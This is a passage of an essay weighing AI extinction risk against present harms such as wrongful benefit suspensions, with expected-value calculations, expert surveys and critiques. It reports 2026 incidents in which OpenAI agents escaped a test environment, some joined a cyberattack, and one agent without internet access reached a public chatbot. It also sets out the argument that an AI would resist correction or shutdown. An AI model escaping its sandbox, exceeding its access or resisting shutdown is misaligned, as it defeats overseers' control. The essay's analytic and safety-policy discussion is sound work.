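The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts this argument, although in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He is appalled that people who think otherwise keep building them. He would stop only work on agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days without supervision. He thinks the companies could stop this work at almost no cost to their projected revenue, but gives no figures.

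The third premise fits Coxon's job better than Hubinger's. A pretraining researcher makes models more capable, while an alignment researcher tries to make them safer. The distinction isn't perfect, because models that follow instructions more reliably are also easier to sell, and the sales pay for the next model. Still, someone who accepts the argument has a much stronger reason to leave a pretraining team than an alignment team. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise.

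### Whether others would build it anyway

Marks said that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they worry about less responsible competitors. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, everyone could be in more danger.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if two companies race, 11 per cent if only the careful one stops, and 2 per cent if both stop. The careful company would increase the risk by stopping alone. But if the other company also considers itself the careful one and reasons the same way, both will keep racing and the risk will stay at 10 per cent. So fear of competitors may justify continuing for now, but only if the company also makes a serious effort to get everyone to stop. A company that is serious about this should be willing to say publicly that it would stop if its rivals did. Amodei supports coordination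 to slow development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The excuse also depends on facts that can change. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Los Alamos project because he feared a German atomic bomb. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, and that it could help people justify pressing ahead.

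An individual employee usually argues that if she left, the company would hire someone else. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. If only the results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the important fact that George himself would be making the weapons. A researcher who agrees with Williams can't excuse her work by pointing to her replacement. If she disagrees, she has to admit that an easily replaced employee also does little good by staying.

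### Whether careful people should be inside

Amodei answers that careful developers can change how the whole industry behaves. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices persuaded them to join Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but acknowledges that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

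That admission makes the defence hard to assess. Anthropic's work would be justified only if its example and research reduced the risk by more than its competition added, and nobody has measured either effect. Gold and colleagues point out that Anthropic began when employees worried about safety left OpenAI to build AI more responsibly. Coxon eventually complained that the two companies were racing each other.

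A careful insider also needs the power to stop dangerous work. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He described this as an experiment and a first small step. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers it hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop and not just slow down. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous capabilities will still be six model generations away when AI systems begin to improve themselves. The 14-day waits would then add 84 days in total.

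Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. But Hubinger worries that the company isn't clearly on track to build it safely, and an employee can share that worry while agreeing that safe AI is possible. The promise would be more useful if Anthropic said what evidence would make it stop, as Compton supposedly did. Without such a statement, each employee has to decide for herself when to leave.

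### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he rightly counts such deaths among the harms of delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Even someone who accepts Amodei's hopes can ask how much risk they justify.

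About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI could prevent half of those deaths, so that each year of delay costs 30 million lives. There are about 8 billion people to lose if everyone dies. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

30 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

This is a low threshold for someone who puts that chance above 10 per cent. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. On his view, the benefits are therefore a reason to build AI eventually, but a poor reason to build it fast. The same calculation counts against a delay that does nothing for safety, so it matters how the companies would use the time.

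An average also hides differences between people. The researcher would be risking the lives of both someone dying of cancer, who might reasonably accept a 10 per cent risk for the chance of a cure, and a healthy ten-year-old, who has much more to lose.

### Whether governments can consent for everyone

Nobody can ask 8 billion people individually for their agreement, so it has to come through governments, as it does for air traffic and power stations. Amodei accepts that society must have a say in how AI is used. Coxon put the point more sharply, writing that the final stage of AI development should not begin "from a private company's Slack" (its workplace chat program).

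In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a pause on the riskier experiments. The council appointed a board of residents who did not work in the field. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended allowing the research with stricter safeguards than the national guidelines required. The council made their recommendations law.

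The American arrangements for AI fall well short of that. Gold and colleagues report that the government's framework for reviewing new models is voluntary, its details will not be public, and many of its standards will be classified. Voters can't judge a risk, or punish a politician for accepting it, if they don't know what the government has agreed to. Even an open decision by the US government would not bind or represent people in other countries, who would die in the same catastrophe. Researchers who justify their work by public consent are relying on consent that governments have not yet obtained.

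## The argument that existential risk should come first

A danger to everyone gives AI companies a reason to be careful. It takes a further argument to show that a government or charity with limited money should deal with that danger before it deals with wrongly stopped benefits or biased hiring. The usual argument relies on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up:

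1. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of control, would be far worse than any other harm AI is likely to cause.
2. The chance that AI will cause it is not negligible.
3. People can lower that chance by working on it.
4. People should put their effort where it does the most expected good.
5. So they should put it into existential risk before present harms.

The premises do not quite establish the conclusion. If effort can reduce an enormous harm only a little, people may do more good by removing a modest one. The argument therefore depends on how much the next million dollars, or the next year of someone's work, would achieve on each problem. Its defenders believe the stakes are so large that the comparison is rarely close. Premise 4 also leaves out who suffers a harm and who caused it, which critics who object on grounds of justice consider a mistake.

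### Counting only people alive now

About 8 billion people are alive. If a programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, say from 10 per cent to 9.99, the number of lives it saves in expectation is:

8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000

The programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everybody and otherwise changes nothing. With a world population of about 8 billion, the expected number of deaths prevented is 800,000. For comparison, Robodebt claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. That was a serious wrong, but few people would rather prevent it than prevent 800,000 deaths.

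Whether the programme is the best use of money depends on its cost. Suppose it costs $1 billion, and a health charity can save a life for $5,000. The charity could save 200,000 people for $1 billion, so the programme does better if it lowers the risk by more than 0.0025 percentage points. Nobody can measure the risk before and after, so nobody knows whether a particular programme achieves even this very small reduction.

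Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, using the kind of cost-benefit analysis that the US government uses for road safety. For AI, they start from Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk over the next century, which he reached by multiplying a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by a 20 per cent chance that such AI leads to catastrophe. Adding his figures for the other two dangers, they calculate that an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

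They then propose ten years of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They work out the benefit to Americans as follows:

- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
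- The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a statistical life is $7 million, which makes these lives worth $1.27 trillion.
- Because the benefit may come later than the cost, they discount it at 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious. With the ones they prefer, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

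The weakest input is the estimated 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. The defense of this estimate is a judgment that, across many imagined versions of the coming decade, the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. The value of a statistical life is also open to doubt, because American agencies derive it mainly from the flawed studies of hazard pay. If the true figure were $1 million, the benefit would drop to about $92 billion, well below the cost.

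At most $10 billion of the spending is for AI. On the cautious assumptions, that amount would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, so the case for spending at least that much is fairly strong. But a policy can pass a cost-benefit test without deserving priority. Speeding up appeals for benefit claimants might also pass, in which case the government should fund both.

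### Adding future generations

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, or the main one. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Nick Bostrom and Ord conclude that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important.

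Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with 8 billion people in each century. Then 80 trillion people are still to come, and lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 8 billion lives in expectation. That is 10,000 times the expected number saved if we count only people alive now.

Many people reject this step because someone who never exists cannot be harmed. They can still think extinction would be worse than the deaths it involves. It would end art, science and every project people hoped others would continue, and Ord adds that it would betray the earlier generations who built what we have.

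Shulman and Thornley have a different objection, which is that the longtermist argument proves too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should make extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would remove any government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley therefore advise longtermists to ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

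In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach ask who would decide on such sacrifices and who would make them. They say it would be absurd for governments to devote a quarter of all human resources to stopping asteroids, though they agree that the danger deserves some money. A longtermist can agree, since a large strike is very unlikely in any one century and a few good telescopes would find most of the dangerous objects, so extra money would achieve less and less. Spending on AI safety also has diminishing returns, so even a longtermist shouldn't spend everything on it.

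### What experts estimate

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in September, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher. Evan Hubinger, for example, estimated the odds at more than 10 per cent within a decade.

Studies of larger groups give a better idea of the range. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to one of their questions about extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave their estimates. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues let researchers name their own worries.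 For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise.

| Study | Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 researchers; about 15% of those invited took part in the survey | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
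| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts and superforecasters whom the organisers recruited | Medians of about 3% for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3,718 of the 4,260 researchers in the survey, which had a response rate of 7.6% | 3% named existential risk |
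| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Probability of a catastrophe within five years from each of 24 risks | A panel of 272 experts | Above 10% for 18 of the risks |

In the 2023 survey, the mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The question also combines extinction with "disempowerment", which people may understand in different ways. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the researchers framed the question. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38 per cent figure, but notes that respondents gave this answer on the assumption that AI can outperform people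 at every task.

Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. The organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question before the event, and the average answer was 50.5 per cent, but people who choose to attend a discussion of extinction are unlikely to be typical.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that questions like Grace's treat researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and that the 3 per cent in their own survey is a corrective. Their criticism is fair, but their question measures what researchers worry about most, not how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still worry most about malicious use, which 11 per cent named. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, which the team counted separately although loss of control is one of the main ways AI might cause extinction. The survey's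 response rate was also low. It was 7.6 per cent counting everyone who started the survey, and the 3,718 people who answered this question were only 3.7 per cent of those invited.

The Delphi results sound more alarming than they are, because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Neil Thompson, as saying that risks at this level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. He may be right, but the experts weren't estimating the risk of extinction.

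Nobody can check these figures against past extinctions, but the second premise doesn't require the higher estimates. Even the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent would mean about 30 million expected deaths among people alive now.

### Evidence on loss of control

Because no AI system has permanently escaped human control, people who expect one to do so rely on an argument that Swoboda and colleagues set out in steps:

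1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do, much as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.
2. Whatever goal the system has, staying in operation and acquiring resources will help it to achieve that goal.
3. If AI systems learn to improve themselves, they may soon become far more capable than people.
4. When people notice that the goal is wrong, they will try to change it or shut the system down, and the system will have a reason to resist.
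5. A system that is much more capable than people will probably succeed.

This argument is about a sudden loss of control and leaves aside slower routes to catastrophe. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi objected that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness, or misalignment that engineers could not fix. He also pointed out that human researchers had come up with every major advance in how AI systems are built. That evidence is now partly out of date, because AI systems write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research. This is still different from a system that redesigns itself without people.

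The incidents of 2026 bear on the other steps. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model for long tasks had failed in ways the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI suspended access to it. The model's persistence had given it more chances to do things nobody wanted. The same month, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and announced better security in August.

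It happened again on a smaller scale on 20 September. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that an agent meant to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause training of its most advanced models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

These incidents support the first step and part of the second. The agents did things their makers did not want, and they got around restrictions. But the September agent was working on a search task, and a chatbot is an obvious place to look for answers, so its behaviour can be explained without supposing that it was trying to survive or gain power. People also stopped the agents once they noticed. Most worryingly, the September escape happened a month after OpenAI announced its improvements. The incidents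 are not enough to distinguish a 2 per cent risk of extinction from a 20 per cent risk, but they make a confident estimate near zero harder to defend.

### Why a high risk can make the future worth less

Longtermists often believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) shows that the first belief can undermine the second.

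Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all the later ones, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is:

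*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The level of risk cancels out. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, halving it for this century raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival secures five centuries' worth of value on average. If the risk is 2 per cent, halving it raises the chance by only 1 point, but survival secures 50 centuries' worth. The gain is half a century's value in both cases. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only *v*, the value of one century.

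A century of human life is still worth a great deal. If the risk is a constant 10 per cent per century and 8 billion people live in each century, lowering this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points would save about 8 million lives in expectation. That is ten times the figure when only people alive now are counted, but a thousandth of the figure when humanity is assumed to last a million years. Thorstad's result therefore doesn't affect the version of the argument based on present people, but it removes most of the value that future generations seemed to add.

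Even under more hopeful assumptions, reducing existential risk may not have astronomical value. Suppose each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as the present one. If the risk is a constant 20 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only half as much as the present century. If centuries don't grow in value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

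The best reply is that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was passing through a "time of perils", when it had the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. If people survive this period and later centuries are very safe, survival now secures a long future. Thorstad calculates the value, in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, and his figures show how much depends on both conditions.

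| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The values fall from left to right because humanity would probably not reach safety. If existential risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity has about a one in nine chance of surviving ten dangerous centuries and a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. She should do everything she can to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

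Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united, but doesn't explain how this would make the world hundreds of times safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner has a more detailed argument, based on an economic model in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that most of the risk comes from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Each country also has an incentive to let others pay for safety.

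Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. If people learned to control AI systems far more capable than themselves, these systems might help prevent later catastrophes. The period of danger would then be relatively short, and reducing the risk from AI could be worth a great deal. But a system powerful enough to prevent every later catastrophe might also be one that people could never remove from power, which could itself be an existential catastrophe in the wide sense of the term.

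### Whether effort lowers the risk

The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can compare this century with one in which people did less about AI. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to estimate the risks again, assuming that governments and companies took "pragmatic" precautions. The number of risks with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. This suggests the experts think precautions help, but dangerous AI capabilities remained among the five, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

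OpenAI's experience is mixed as well. The company showed that it could stop training when it wanted to. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, would stay on hold while it studied smaller ones. OpenAI also wants international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. But its first round of security improvements did not prevent the September escape, and a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it likes.

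El Louadi rates the tractability of misaligned superintelligence as "near-zero" and argues that nobody can design rules for a system that doesn't exist. Yet he also says standard techniques have reduced catastrophic failures in existing models by orders of magnitude. If that is true, researchers can at least make progress on today's systems, and the question is how much of that progress will carry over to more capable ones.

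Work meant to reduce existential risk could also increase it, for instance if alignment research makes models easier to sell and so speeds up the AI race. Suppose a programme has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 0.004 points, which saves 320,000 lives in expectation. If the true chances are 50 and 50, the expected number of lives saved is zero. The huge stakes don't help, because they increase the possible damage as much as the possible benefit. An agency that repairs a faulty benefits formula can be fairly sure that it is helping.

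This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer work that is unlikely to do harm, such as testing models before release or securing their training environments. With 8 billion lives at stake, even a modest chance that such work helps is enough to justify it, so the uncertainty is a much weaker reason to do nothing.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Suppose a stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a quadrillion lives in return. The man doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the stranger can name a number of lives large enough to make paying the better bet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Paying would be foolish, so many of them conclude that tiny probabilities of vast stakes should not determine our choices, and some think the argument for putting existential risk first makes the same mistake.

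Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. He defends the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk that AI poses to the whole species, and an estimate of 10 per cent is a million times higher.

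Price is right about the total risk, since nobody would call it fanatical to avoid a 10 per cent chance of death. But the expected-value argument depends on how much an action changes the risk, and this can be tiny even when the risk is large. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000. A programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is exactly at that threshold, and a donor who pays for a millionth of the programme has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction.

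Even so, the donor's position is unlike the mugging. A million such donors together would lower everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and governments regularly require safety measures with smaller benefits. Wearing a seat belt is reasonable even though it will probably never save the person wearing it. The objection would apply if the donors had no better grounds for expecting the programme to work than the man has for believing the stranger, which is another reason evidence for the third premise matters so much.

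The objection is much stronger against the longtermist version, even if the total risk is 10 per cent. With 80 trillion people still to come, lowering the risk by one in a billion would save 80,000 lives in expectation. A strict longtermist would have to choose this over saving 79,000 people alive today for certain. Someone who finds that choice unacceptable can still accept the argument based on people alive now, because the same reduction in risk would then save only eight lives in expectation.

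## The argument that present harms should come first

People who would address wrongly stopped benefits and biased hiring first usually give several reasons at once. They argue that these harms certainly exist, that institutions owe the victims a remedy, that officials can test whether a remedy works, and that talk of extinction suits powerful companies. Someone could accept any one of these reasons and reject the others.

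### Certainty

One of the fullest versions of the argument from certainty is a reply to the 2023 statement on extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Governments and researchers have limited money and attention.
2. Researchers have documented the harms of surveillance, bias and manipulation, whereas extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely and depends on technology that doesn't exist.
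3. If that danger became realistic, people would see it coming.
4. So they should deal with present harms first, and reconsider if the warning signs appear.

Richards and colleagues would let some research on existential risk continue, but would not make it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Richards and colleagues base the third premise on what they call checkpoints. AI systems need people to mine metals, run power stations, make chips and lay cables. A system that killed everyone would soon stop working unless machines did all of this. Building such a fully automated economy would take many visible steps, and people could intervene at each one. They add that robotics improves much more slowly than software.

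But a checkpoint protects people only if they stop at it. OpenAI paused some training after its agents escaped in July 2026, but another agent escaped in September. The premise also assumes that a system plans sensibly for its own survival, and one with a badly specified goal might not. The gap in robotics may be closing too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, the more cautious of the two forecasters he interviewed, expects AI systems in 2027 to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, though that is still far from automating a copper mine.

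The second premise is about evidence. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, as conceding that there are no actuarial statistics for the risk it poses, as there are for asteroid strikes. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper from the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, similarly objects that a probability for a coin toss comes from repeated trials, while a probability for superhuman AI comes from asking experts what they think. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call such figures "too unreliable to inform policy" in the title of a 2024 essay, listed in *At a glance*, an index of their essays.

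The usual reply is that a lower probability reduces a risk's weight without removing it. A homeowner who knows that the tap drips, and only suspects that the wiring is faulty, may still be right to call the electrician first. An estimate can also be unreliable without being low. Someone who finds extinction probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 20 per cent equally plausible should act as if the probability were about 7 per cent, their average. Richards and colleagues' claim that extinction is "extremely unlikely" is also an estimate, and it too lacks support from actuarial data.

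But the 7 per cent comes almost entirely from the highest of the three figures. Anyone could raise it by naming a larger number, so the method's value depends on the reasons for taking each figure seriously. The critics have a point here, because many published estimates come with no reasons an outsider could check.

The record on present harms is also less solid than the argument suggests. El Louadi divides AI risks into "observable" and "speculative" ones and puts job losses in the first group, citing more than 300 million jobs at risk. That figure is a forecast, not a count of jobs already lost. He also lists the concentration of computing power in a few companies as observable, but rates the chance of doing much about it as low, so even an observable harm may be hard to reduce.

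Jecker and colleagues make a more modest version of the argument, that the response to AI should be in proportion to the response to other existential risks. They find it plausible that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity, and think it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about those. The principle is sensible, but they give no estimates for the comparison. Toby Ord estimated the risk over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10 for AI. Someone who accepted both his figures and the principle of proportion would spend more on AI.

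### Justice

A man who owes his builder $500 can't refuse to pay because a malaria charity would do more good with the money. The argument from justice applies the same thought to people whom algorithms have wronged:

1. An institution that wrongs someone owes her a remedy.
2. Her claim doesn't lapse because the money would do more good elsewhere.
3. Small chances of benefit to many other people don't add up to something that outweighs her claim.
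4. So the institution must remedy the wrong before it spends money on slightly reducing existential risk.

Loi and colleagues defend the second premise by objecting that expected-value calculations treat rights as one more quantity to weigh, so any catastrophe with enough victims will outweigh them. Jecker and colleagues add that a theory that requires people to maximise the good can excuse sacrificing the rights of people alive today.

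The conclusion applies only to whoever committed the wrong. A housing agency that stopped a woman's payments by mistake owes her the money and an explanation. A charitable foundation that has never judged a benefit claim owes her neither, so this argument has no bearing on what the foundation should fund. A government has to compensate the people it wrongs and also protect everyone from disasters, but putting compensation first would rarely stop it from providing that protection.

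The strongest reply is that imposing a risk of death on everyone wrongs living people too. If a company believes its work has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, it is exposing the housing claimant to that risk without asking her. She has a complaint now, even if she never comes to harm, just as she would against a neighbour who stored explosives under her bedroom.

This reply doesn't require anyone to add up small chances across billions of people. It is enough to compare one person's complaint with another's. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs a claimant $1,600, and the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Her loss is then about as bad as a 1.6-in-10,000 chance of death:

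$1,600 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.00016

A 10 per cent chance of death is more than 600 times worse. The comparison is crude, since the studies behind such values are weak and a false accusation of cheating hurts in ways that money doesn't measure. But the gap is large enough that someone who cares only about individual claims should take existential risk very seriously if she believes the 10 per cent estimate.

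The reply supports restraining companies more than it supports funding research. If a company stopped work that exposed the claimant to a 10 per cent risk of death, she would gain a great deal. If her government paid for a research programme that lowered that risk by 1 in 10,000, the benefit to her would be worth $1,000 on the same scale, which is less than the $1,600 she lost. So a person who reasons this way could demand that companies stop building dangerous systems and still put compensation ahead of safety research.

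In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that if the executives who signed the statement on extinction thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. They doubted that most signatories believed these systems were so dangerous. Richards and colleagues drew a similar inference from researchers' reluctance to see their field shut down or regulated like nuclear weapons.

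In 2026 that inference is much weaker, because some people who expect catastrophe do ask for drastic measures. One of them, in a January essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. People also often keep doing things they believe are dangerous, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what they think.

### Feedback

A benefits agency that changes its program can count wrongful suspensions before and after, and keep the change only if it helped. Suppose the program wrongly suspends 1,000 people's benefits a year, and each year's revision removes a fifth of the remaining errors. After five revisions, there are about 330 wrongful suspensions a year. Someone who works on preventing extinction has nothing comparable to count. If half of her changes help and half do harm, and she can't tell which, five years of work may achieve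 nothing.

Lazar and colleagues therefore want to concentrate on what people can study and control, which they take to be existing AI systems, their immediate successors and the institutions around them. They also ask why anyone should trust society to handle the risks of future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling the risks it already faces.

To get feedback on present harms, however, an agency has to look for its errors, and someone needs both the power and a reason to correct them. Robodebt ran for years despite an obvious flaw, and outsiders still do not know the error rate of the software in Medicare's WISeR programme.

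The deeper reply is that trial and error works only while people survive the errors, and some disasters allow no second attempt. The physicists at Los Alamos had to rely on calculation for that reason. Engineers who must avoid even a single failure also learn from near misses and from tests on smaller systems. AI safety researchers can do the same by measuring whether a model cheats on its tasks, whether a monitor detects the cheating, and whether an agent escapes its test environment.

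Researchers can't yet measure whether lessons from current systems will hold for much more capable ones. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview with Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He thinks that better ways to grade models and stop them from gaming their rewards will help for the next few generations. But he believes that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If he is right, researchers will get useful feedback until mistakes become irreversible.

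Waiting for more evidence also has risks. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on governing AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, argues that society must start building the institutions to govern such AI before it arrives, because they will take years to build. This argument partly supports Lazar and colleagues, because auditors and courts that learn to check a benefits program now would have some of the skills they need later. But it doesn't support doing only work that produces quick results.

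### Power

Some critics object more to who gets to talk about extinction than to claims about how likely it is. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, whom Jecker and colleagues quote, want regulation based on science that investigates real harms, "not glorified press releases about existential risks". Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the effort to build general AI grew out of ideologies with roots in eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of safety to evade accountability.

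Loi and colleagues explain how the framing could suit companies. If superintelligence never appears, companies lose nothing by having worried about it, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. A company can therefore look responsible without changing anything it sells today, whereas a rule making it liable for biased decisions would cost it money this year.

Regulation aimed at rogue AI could also protect large companies from competitors. Suppose a licence to train advanced models costs $20 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion a year, but 20 per cent for a start-up that takes in $100 million. Lazar and colleagues warned against people who want to profit from bringing AI to the public and also be the ones who protect the public from it.

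Funders also have influence. According to Loi and colleagues, Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. The organisation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement gave the funder access, but Heinrich might have acted the same way without the adviser. Jecker and colleagues note that effective altruists are typically young, white, male graduates from North America or Europe, and doubt that such a group can speak for all of humanity.

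All of this could be true and the danger could still be real. An umbrella seller gains from a forecast of rain, but the way to check the forecast is to look at the weather. Gebru and Torres's history of the ideas doesn't settle the matter either, since a warning with disreputable origins can be correct.

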